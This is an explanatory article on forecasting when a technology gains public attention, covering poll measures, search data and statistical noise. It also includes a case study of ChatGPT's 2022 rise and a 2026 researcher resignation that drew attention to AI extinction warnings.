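# Forecasting when an emerging technology gains public attention

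## What does it mean for a technology to become salient, and how is salience measured?

Forecasting public attention to a technology means estimating when people outside the field that builds it will start to treat it as one of the issues of the day, and for how long. It draws on technology forecasting, which tries to estimate when a machine or method will first work, and on the study of public opinion. Pollsters and political scientists have tracked what the public is thinking about since the 1930s, when George Gallup began asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public attention and technical progress often happen at different times. A technology can work for years before voters or legislators notice it, and attention can surge in a month when nothing technical has changed.

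Salience is how much attention an issue gets relative to everything else competing for attention. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the issue directly. Concern can be high while salience is low. In July 2026, 63% of American voters were more concerned than excited about artificial intelligence (AI) and 14% were more excited, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). In the same month, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned computers or technology.

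The capability date is when a technology can first do the task in question. The salience date is when a stated measure of attention first crosses a stated threshold. The lag is the time from the capability date to the salience date. It can be negative, as with human cloning, which the US House of Representatives voted to ban in 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being. The lag can also continue indefinitely. The error-correcting codes in every mobile phone have worked for decades, but pollsters have never asked about them. Both dates depend on the definitions chosen, so the same technology can have an early salience date on one measure, a late one on another and none on a third.

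Anyone planning around a new technology needs to know both the capability date and the salience date. Benefits and harms can begin at the capability date, but the political support needed to do much about them tends to come with public attention. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) notes that legislators learn from letters, calls and polls which problems their constituents think are pressing, and choose what to work on partly on that basis. An official who drafts a rule long before the salience date may find nobody willing to work on it, and one who starts afterwards may find that the legislature has already voted on someone else's text. A two-year study has to begin two years before the decisions it is meant to inform. A campaign that spends its budget too early advertises to people who are paying attention to other things. The lag itself also matters,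 because people are using the technology, or living with its effects, under little public scrutiny.

### The most important problem question

The usual measure of salience in the United States is a Gallup poll question. Interviewers telephone a random sample of adults and ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. Gallup then sorts the replies into categories and publishes the percentage of respondents who mentioned each one. The July 2026 table named 48 categories. Respondents may give more than one answer, so the percentages added up to between 133% and 140% in the first seven months of 2026. A category mentioned by fewer than 0.5% of respondents gets a star instead of a number. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", got either a star or 1% during those months.

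The question appeals to forecasters for two reasons. Respondents name an issue without prompting, so their answers show what was already near the front of their minds. The wording has also hardly changed in decades, so forecasters can compare very different technologies. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the format experimentally and concluded that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns.

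The answers are harder to interpret because, as Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, the question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how badly they think it is going. In his model, each person gives an issue a weight, b, for how much it matters to her. The size of the problem is the distance between what she wants, S, and what she is getting, Q. Her score for the issue is b × |S − Q|, and she names the issue with the highest score. An issue that matters a great deal to her therefore scores zero if she is getting what she wants.

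A new technology can become the problem a voter names as most important even if her view of it hasn't changed. Suppose she gives inflation a weight of 0.3 and AI a weight of 0.2, and rates the size of the problem at 5 for inflation and 6 for AI. Multiplying weight by size gives inflation 1.5 and AI 1.2, so she names inflation. A year later, prices have settled and she rates the inflation problem at 3. Inflation now scores 0.9 and AI still scores 1.2, so she names AI.

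This happens in real survey data. In Gallup answers from 1945 to 1972, Wlezien found that mentions of foreign affairs and of the economy tended to move in opposite directions, though the trade-off disappeared after 1972. Good Authority, a website on which political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of an especially hot summer or a flood, which can push crime or health care out of voters' minds even when neither has improved. The space available to a new issue therefore changes a good deal, and forecasting AI's share of answers partly means forecasting wars and prices. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, economic problems stood at 46% in October 2022 and 24% in September 2025. War in the Middle East rose from less than 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, while immigration fell from 20% to 11%.

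Some surveys ask for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings and found that answers to the "issue" version still mostly follow how bad people think things are. Respondents may also differ in whose priorities they report. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguishes those who name the issue most important to themselves from those who name whatever they think tops the national agenda. This ambiguity is a serious problem for studying voting, but it matters less for dating when a technology gained attention, because a person who repeats what dominates the news has still noticed it.

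Sorting the answers into categories adds error, especially for a subject like AI. A respondent who says that chatbots are taking jobs could be counted under unemployment, and one who complains that data centers have raised her electricity bill could be counted under energy or the cost of living. Broad categories give fairly similar results across methods. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) used an AI tool to group voters' free answers in June 2026 and put the economy at 34%, close to the 36% that Gallup recorded that month for all economic problems together. But a new coding rule could double the size of a category with only ten people in it.

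### How the form of the question changes the answer

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in several other ways between January and August 2026. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) had voters choose from a list of issues. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, ranked 39 issues by importance and asked people how concerned they were about particular effects of AI on work.

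| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January to July | Name the most important problem, no list | Under 0.5% or 1% (computers and technology) |
| Navigator Research, May | Pick Congress's top priority from a list | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Pick the biggest issue from a list of 16 | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | The same, counting second choices | 4% |
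| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues, method not stated | 29th, and the fastest riser over a year |
| Echelon Insights, June | Say whether AI will help or harm humanity | 43% harm, 36% help |
| Emerson College Polling, July | Say whether they are more concerned or excited | 63% concerned |
| Blue Rose Research, March | Say whether they are concerned that government has no plan for AI job losses | 79% concerned |

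The Blue Rose ranking spread most widely. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion in importance to voters. This is consistent with the 1% figures, because AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues and those five were among the ten below it. The order near the bottom of a long list also depends heavily on method. On the Echelon list, seven of the 16 issues, including AI, climate change and gun rights, were each the first choice of 1% of voters. When second choices are counted, climate change (6%) is ahead of AI (4%), with guns and abortion at 2%.

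A ranking can still pick up movement that Gallup's question misses. If AI climbed from 38th place to 29th, hardly anyone would yet call it the country's biggest problem, so Gallup's table would show a star both before and after. *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* develops one way to build such a ranking. Respondents see two issues at a time and choose which matters more, then repeat this with other pairs, and their choices are used to estimate a score for every issue. Every respondent therefore provides information about minor issues too. Blue Rose's slides show that AI rose, but they don't include the scores or the question wording, so readers can't tell how far AI is from the issues ranked near it.

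Offering respondents a list of issues did little to raise AI's share, which was 1% in both polls that tried it. The share stays low because respondents have to put AI ahead of everything else. Larger issues show how much percentages can rise when people may give more answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025) asked respondents to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words, and 44% mentioned immigration and 41% health care. A month later, Gallup had immigration at 10% and health care at 5%. The questions differ in other ways too, since AP-NORC asked about government priorities and used broad groupings, but a forecaster who confuses the two scales will be wrong by a factor of four or more.

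Questions that offer a list of issues have their own problems. An issue can't register until a pollster includes it. Navigator had no AI option in its four previous waves, so there is no earlier figure to compare with AI's 1% in May 2026. Results also depend on how the list groups related issues. Data for Progress' *Inflation and the Economy Consistently Rank as Top Issues Among Likely Voters* describes merging the economy, jobs and inflation into a single option in January 2024. That option drew 27% of voters, and a follow-up question showed that about half of them meant inflation. A list with separate entries for "AI", "jobs" and "energy prices" would split up people whose worries about all three have the same source.

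The time and place named in the question can matter more than any of this. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly gave 906 Americans one of four wordings. Asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. Changing "the country" to "the world" raised that to 7%, and also asking about the future raised it to 14%. The last group was asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", and 25% named the environment, more than named anything else. Across the four wordings, mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10%. A telephone survey that November found a similar gap, with 2% naming the environment under the usual wording and 21% under the last one. Many of the harms people fear from AI also lie in the future and cross borders, so the standard question probably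 understates how seriously people take AI. It may still be the better guide to what they will press their representatives about this year.

Direct questions about concern don't make respondents prioritize, since a person can be concerned about everything at once. The answers also change easily with the wording. In March 2026 Blue Rose found 52% of Americans concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56% concerned about losing one in the next year *because of AI*. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI ought to be worried about losing a job at all, so the mention of AI must have raised some of the answers. Another of the firm's slides shows 18% of people optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 44% optimistic about its future development. Concern can't be used to date when a technology became salient, but it is worth tracking with the wording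 held fixed, because it may show how much latent support an event could activate.

### What one per cent is worth

Most new technologies that register at all in an open-ended poll are named by about 1% of respondents, and at that level sampling error obscures most differences. If ten people in a poll of 1,000 name a technology, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one) is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000, which is 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points.

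Now suppose that the next poll shows 2%, or twenty people. It is tempting to write that attention has doubled. The standard error of the difference between the polls is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0054,

so the rise of 0.01 is 1.84 standard errors. Significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. A gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would turn up about one time in fifteen if opinion had stood still.

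Pooling four polls from before the suspected change and four from after it gives 4,000 people on each side, with 40 mentions before and 80 after. This halves the standard error to 0.0027, so the same one-point rise is now 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

Those calculations assume a simple random sample, but real polls are less precise. A simple random sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of ±2.8 points for a figure near 50%. Gallup states ±4 because it has to weight some respondents up and others down to match the population, which adds noise. The square of 4/2.8 is about 2, so Gallup's 1,200 interviews are roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 600. If the same loss of precision applies to a poll of 1,000, the rise from 1% to 2% shrinks to 1.3 standard errors. Pooling two polls on each side of the comparison would bring it back to 1.84, which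 is still below the threshold, while pooling four on each side would raise it to 2.6, which is above it.

Rounding makes small percentages even less precise. A published 1% can mean anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, and a published 2% anything from 1.5% to just under 2.5%. In a poll of 1,000, one respondent can be enough to move the published figure from 1% to 2%.

This noise affects the salience date because a noisy series can cross a low threshold by chance. Suppose that the true share naming a technology is steady at 0.4%, and that a pollster interviews 1,200 people every month. On average, about five of them will name it. If six do, the share rounds up and the pollster reports 1% instead of a star. The chance of six or more is about 35% in any given month, and the chance of this happening at least once in three months is roughly 72%. A forecaster who sets the threshold at "the first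 1% in Gallup" has therefore chosen a date that depends more on sampling chance than on public attention. Forecasting questions based on Gallup's figure are subject to the same noise.

The remedies delay detection. Eight monthly polls establish that a rise happened somewhere in the middle of the series, but they take two thirds of a year. An analyst who wants to date the rise from a single poll has to wait for a larger increase. From a starting level of 1%, and allowing for weighting, a poll of 1,000 people needs to show nearly 3% before the rise is clear. A threshold of 3%, or a rule that two polls in a row must cross a lower threshold, gives a date that another analyst would reproduce.

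### Searches, page views and news

Gallup asks its question once a month, and Napolitan News Service has asked voters its own version in consecutive weeks. Data on online activity arrive daily and cover far more people, so many analysts use Google Trends, a free tool that charts interest in a search term over time. Google says it takes a sample of searches, drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period, and divides the number of searches for the term by all searches in the same place and time range. It then scales the result from 0 to 100, with rare terms shown as 0. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can create a false spike in the chart for a rarely used term.

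Every point on a Google Trends graph is relative to the graph's highest point, as the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends Understanding the data* explains, so a new peak lowers all the earlier values. If a term accounts for 2 of every million searches in January and 8 in June, the graph shows 25 and 100. If the term then reaches 40 per million in September, a new graph shows 5 for January and 20 for June. Any term common enough to chart also reaches 100 at some point when graphed on its own, so "passes 50 on Google Trends" is useless as a threshold. A usable threshold compares the technology with something steadier on the same graph, such as a common food or a well-known sport. Google recommends such comparisons.

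Search interest is measured as a share of all searches, so if searches for a technology double while all searches double, the line stays flat. Google advises choosing a "topic", which combines spellings, languages and alternative names, over a literal "term". This helps with a string as short as "AI", but it doesn't distinguish between reasons for searching. When a technology is also a consumer product, much of the search series reflects use. Someone who searches for a chatbot's name to open it counts the same as someone who has just read that she might lose her job to it.

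A measure based on searches can stop tracking what it is meant to measure, as happened with Google Flu Trends. Google used search terms to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes after a delay. The system had a clear target, an enormous amount of data and an official figure to check against, but by February 2013 it was predicting more than double the CDC's proportion, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014).

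Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to University of Nebraska–Lincoln lecture slides that summarize the research. One week's error also helped to predict the next week's. The system's builders had matched a huge number of search terms to a small number of flu records, and some of the best matches were just common winter searches. The first version therefore partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic altogether because the pandemic came outside the usual flu season.

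*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same researchers on the next flu season, names two likely causes. Google kept changing what its search engine suggested and displayed, which changes how people search whether or not more of them are ill. Its engineers also left the CDC's earlier reports out of the model, and this omission hurt the estimates more. Lazer and colleagues got better estimates than either source gave alone by combining the searches with the delayed CDC data and recalibrating as each new report came in.

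A forecaster of attention can partly copy that repair by using searches to fill the weeks between polls and resetting the level whenever a new poll appears. But attention has no official count like the CDC data that flu modellers used to correct their estimates, and a poll stuck at 1% is a poor basis for resetting the level. A search series for AI could therefore drift for a long time before anyone had evidence of it. Two causes of drift already exist. People now ask chatbots many questions that they once typed into Google, and Google Trends excludes the searches that Google's own AI features run in the background.

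Wikipedia page views avoid the scaling problem because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes them as daily counts for each article, starting in July 2015, and later peaks don't change earlier counts. But automated software can inflate the counts, and filters catch only part of that traffic. A new article on a particular product can also draw readers who would once have opened "Artificial intelligence", so views of the older article can fall while interest rises. English-language articles have readers all over the world, so their views are a poor measure of interest within any one electorate. The best approach is to add up the views of a fixed group of related articles and divide by total Wikipedia views.

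News volume, usually the share of articles in a fixed set of outlets that mention the technology, measures editors' attention. Public attention often follows it. Gallup observed that health care rose sharply on its list in 1993 and 1994, when the Clinton administration's reform plan filled the news, and fell back once the plan left the news. A keyword count treats all mentions alike, so a front-page warning counts the same as a market report that names a chip company. Once a technology is widespread, reporters also mention it in passing in stories about other things. Counting only headlines removes many of these incidental mentions. Databases also add and drop outlets, and count one agency story many times when many papers carry it, so the set of outlets has to stay the same throughout.

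### Hearings and bills

Elite attention is attention from legislators, officials, executives, experts and editors. Analysts can measure it in government from public records, by counting the congressional hearings on a technology or the bills that mention it. These counts go back decades and have no sampling error, because they include every hearing or bill.

A hearing takes up scarce committee time, so a hearing on AI displaces one on something else, and the hearing count behaves like salience in the strict sense. A bill needs only one member and some staff work. Most bills die in committee, many are copies of bills from the previous Congress, and a single idea often appears once in the House and once in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, every second January, and sponsors then file them again, so bill counts jump early in odd-numbered years whether or not interest has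 grown. Comparing the same months of successive Congresses removes most of this effect. Hearings also become less frequent in August and before elections.

Small counts of hearings are noisy, as small samples are in polls. If hearings occurred at random at a steady rate, a quarter with ten would typically be followed by one with about six to fourteen. An increase from ten to sixteen would look clear but would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The choice of search words can change the total by more than that, since a bill on farm subsidies may mention AI in one clause about crop monitoring, and a hearing on automated credit scoring may never use the term.

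## Why did AI become a public subject with ChatGPT and not with earlier models?

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Most of the technology in it was not new. OpenAI had offered outside access to a similar model since 2020 and to one closely related to ChatGPT since January 2022, but few people outside the software industry noticed. Forecasters can learn a lot from this case because OpenAI published the date of each release and what it had changed.

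### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI (2020) opened it to approved applicants on June 11, 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Users gave the model a few examples of what they wanted. OpenAI planned to start charging that October, and Tech Monitor (2020) reported that free use would stop at 100,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75,000 words.

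The technology press noticed GPT-3, and The Next Web called it "headline-grabbing" before OpenAI began charging for it. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). But people read this text in other companies' search boxes and writing tools. OpenAI removed the waiting list for the GPT-3 API on November 18, 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), though only developers had much use for it.

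The next change was technical and aimed to make the model follow instructions. GPT-3 continues a text, but doesn't necessarily do what the text asks. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, which GPT-3 might follow with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. To address this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers write good answers to sample requests and rank several of the model's answers. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

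OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the workers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training, and OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API on January 27, 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers.

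OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT by applying the same methods to a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The resulting chatbot could answer follow-up questions and was free to use in a browser. VentureBeat covered the launch together with the recent release to API customers of text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback.

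| Date | What changed technically | Who could use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 continues any text | Approved applicants, through an API, with charges from October |
| November 2021 | No new base model | Any developer in a supported country, through the API |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT follows instructions | The same customers, through the same API |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT adds training on conversations | The general public in supported countries, free, in a chat window |

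### How searches, news and user numbers moved

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) tracked a random sample of tweets about AI week by week. The number stayed level until about December 2022 and then climbed quickly. Google searches for "AI" followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. Some of the extra tweets were probably promotional, since "memecoins" and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange) were among the words most typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's launch.

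Search data are a good guide to when attention rose, but a poor one to how much. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes search interest as several orders of magnitude above the previous year's. Google Trends' 0-to-100 scale can't really support that claim, because the name "ChatGPT" started from almost nothing and many of the searches came from people opening the product. Google had no data on ChatGPT as software before June 18, 2023, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). Over the following year, ChatGPT accounted for more than 90% of searches for the major language models.

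News coverage of AI had already grown strongly from about 2014 to 2016, and it was high by historical standards in 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over six times as many, although the paper's abstract says ten. They found the articles through Google Search, which may favor recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles they collected came from before the launch. But coverage also tripled at BuzzFeed and rose more than sixfold at Forbes, and both sites had already been covering AI.

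The coverage took months to build. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) counted 748 headlines about AI in 100 popular outlets in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Outlets also had new products to cover. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to a limited number of users.

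ChatGPT reached 1 million users in as little as five days, Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. The more famous figure of 100 million is much less reliable. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had that many monthly active users in January 2023, and Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the estimate. UBS relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives the underlying number as 123 million monthly unique visitors. Visitors are not the same as users with accounts, and a person who opens a site on a phone and a laptop can count twice.

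Other figures from that winter were far lower. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the New York Times had a more reliable number, more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day, which came from two people with knowledge of the figures. In the same week, Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* put daily visits at five times that number. Forbes guessed "5 million-plus" users in *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), its cover story for February and March. The highest of these estimates is about 25 times the lowest. OpenAI itself announced 100 million *weekly* users on November 6, 2023, according to Gergely's *Inside OpenAI*. A forecasting question on when ChatGPT would reach 100 million users could therefore have resolved in January or in November, depending on the source.

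One statistical test found no break at ChatGPT's launch. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) modelled AI patents together with American searches for 20 AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023. For each month of 2022, they checked whether the model fitted better when they split the data at that month and estimated each side separately. The month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12. The best split was in February, which they had included as a month without a major AI milestone.

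This is weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference. Rafe and Das tested for a change in the joint behavior of patents and searches, not for a rise in searches. They also reduced the 20 search terms to a single index, the pattern that explains most of the terms' movement. That index leaves out a second pattern, which captures the surge in searches about generative AI. Each test had only 24 monthly observations, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of its month.

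### Concern rose months after the launch and stayed up

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The percentages below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Date of poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
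|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI did not jump immediately after ChatGPT's launch, although a chart with one point per year makes it look that way. The 2022 poll began 12 days after the launch, when ChatGPT already had more than a million users, and concern was only one point higher than in 2021. It rose 14 points at some time in the seven months between that poll and the next one. Both polls had more than 11,000 respondents, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points before any allowance for weighting, and the rise is about twenty times that.

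An annual poll can't show which month mattered. Those seven months included the new chatbots from Microsoft and Google, a March open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a May statement in which leading researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a jump at the same time in surveys by the polling company Ipsos. Across the countries surveyed, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The set of countries changed, so that comparison is rougher than Pew's.

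Awareness of AI increased only slightly as concern about it rose. In December 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 26% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all. By the following August, 33% had heard a lot and 56% a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, which leaves about 11% who had heard nothing.

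Pew also broke concern down by awareness, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Among people who had heard a lot, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 31% to 47%. Among those who had heard a little, it rose from 39% to 58%. For the December total to come to 38%, about 46% of those who had heard nothing must have been mainly concerned. Now suppose that awareness had grown as it did, but that concern within each group had stayed at its December level. Total concern in August would have been

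0.33 × 31% + 0.56 × 39% + 0.11 × 46% = 37%,

which is one point *lower* than in December. Greater awareness therefore explains none of the rise. People with the same amount of exposure to the subject had become more worried about it.

One possible reason is that what people heard about AI changed after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people classify 400 sentences that touched on danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one person's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Karanouh found more positive headlines than negative ones, but she used automatic scoring, which may only have reflected the cheerful wording of product announcements. Her data also end on March 29, before much of the spring's public argument about AI risk.

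Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, and sampling error could explain every change between consecutive polls, so the rise in concern was not just a temporary spike. Nor did a change in method cause it, since Pew ran its surveys entirely online until June 2024 and added telephone interviews only after that. Concern may have risen above 52% in the spring of 2023 and partly fallen by August, but the polls were too far apart to show this.

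Concern also stayed at its new level as chatbot use and the models' capabilities changed. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported that traffic to ChatGPT fell for the first time in June 2023, but concern was at 52% a few weeks later. By February 2026 about half of American adults were using chatbots (*Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, The Next Web, 2026) and the models had become far more capable, yet concern was still at 52% that June. The total hides some change, since Pew Research Center found that concern among young adults kept rising.

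Pew's question measures how concerned people are about AI, not how much they think about it. Someone whose answer changes from "equally both" to "more concerned" may not think about AI again until the next survey. After three years in which about half the population was more concerned, 1% or less of Gallup's respondents still named technology as the most important problem.

### A better model, free access or news coverage?

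A new level of ability does not seem to have been enough to draw the public in, because tweets and searches about AI stayed level when that ability first became available. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. His colleague John Schulman said that their scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from ChatGPT's.

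A weaker version of the capability explanation is more plausible. To spread among the public, a chatbot has to give new users a useful answer on their first try. GPT-3 often couldn't do that in 2020, because users had to know how to prompt it. Instruction training mostly removed that requirement, and Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had also helped a great deal. The model had to be easy to use as well as capable, and the benchmarks mostly measured capability.

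Free public access fits the date much better, since users arrived within days of the launch and searches rose within weeks. But access can't be the whole explanation. Fedus had thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many general-purpose chatbots had come before it. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) records that the company removed the waiting list for its image generator, DALL·E, in September 2022, when it had 1.5 million users. By November 3 it had more than 3 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). That is roughly 40,000 new users a day, against 200,000 a day for ChatGPT in its first five days. While DALL·E was growing, the overall volume of tweets and searches about AI hardly changed.

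OpenAI charged heavier users of DALL·E, which made only pictures, whereas ChatGPT was free and could help with homework, emails and computer code. So ChatGPT most likely became a public subject because it was both free to everyone and easy for beginners to use for many everyday purposes. Nobody can say how much each part contributed, because OpenAI changed the price, the interface and the audience on the same day, and there is no parallel case in which it charged for ChatGPT or released it only to developers. The closest comparison is text-davinci-003, which had similar training and came out through the API at almost the same time but never became widely known.

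News coverage came too late to have started the surge. Heaven describes a launch "with zero fanfare", and ChatGPT had its first million users before most of the articles appeared. Users publicized it more at first, and Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. Press coverage better explains what came later. It was still growing in February, and concern rose while the coverage turned more negative. Concern also rose by 19 points among people who had heard only a little about AI. Few of them can have used ChatGPT regularly, so they probably got their impressions secondhand. But coverage and public interest also increase each other, and timing alone can't show how much of the concern the coverage caused.

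If public attention is dated to the rise in searches in December 2022, it came 30 months after GPT-3, about ten months after InstructGPT and at most a few weeks after ChatGPT. If it is dated instead to the first time 3% of Gallup's respondents name AI or technology as the country's most important problem, it had not come by July 2026.

### What a forecaster could have known in mid-2022

By the summer of 2022, readers of OpenAI's announcements could have known that its models now followed instructions and that human judges strongly preferred them to GPT-3. There was also evidence of demand from the general public. DALL·E had 200 testers in April, was admitting 1,000 people a week in May and opened to more than a million from July, according to the timeline in OpenAI (2022). OpenAI limited how fast people could join, so demand must have been at least that high and could have been much higher.

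An outsider couldn't have known that OpenAI would release a free chatbot in November. The timing seems to have depended on competition, as Willison, summarizing the New York Times report, says the company mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged. Knowing the release date would have been of limited help, because OpenAI's own employees badly underestimated the response. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic that says staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed one million users in five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved didn't realize it had launched. Three months later, Leike still couldn't explain why it had spread so fast.

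These people had used the model, knew its price and had seen how test users reacted. Their familiarity with it may even have misled them. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Experts on a technology can therefore be poor judges of how the public will react to it, at least when they are already used to what it can do.

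In mid-2022, a careful forecaster could have separately estimated the chance that a leading company would offer the public a free, instruction-following chatbot within a year and the chance that such a chatbot would become popular if released. For example, estimates of 60% and 15% give an overall chance of 9%. The many earlier chatbots that had failed to catch on were a reason to keep the second estimate low, while DALL·E's growth and the success of instruction training were reasons to raise it. Making the first estimate required tracking who could use the models and at what price, because nothing in the benchmark scores suggested that November would be different.

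## What happened to public attention to AI in September 2026?

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts drew more than 100 million views in about a day, and the idea that AI could cause human extinction spread from specialist circles to the general news. But 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's August poll, and the share was the same in October.

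### The first three weeks

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He made his case in seven posts on the evening of September 8, Pacific time, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested.

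According to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, the episode began with an exclusive in The Wall Street Journal just before 8 p.m. Eastern that evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied overnight, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his reply by 3:33 a.m. Eastern. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting AI far more capable than any person to do what people intend.

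Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The writer Cal Newport, who criticized the posts, found these replies more shocking than the resignation because former employees of AI companies had made such claims before.

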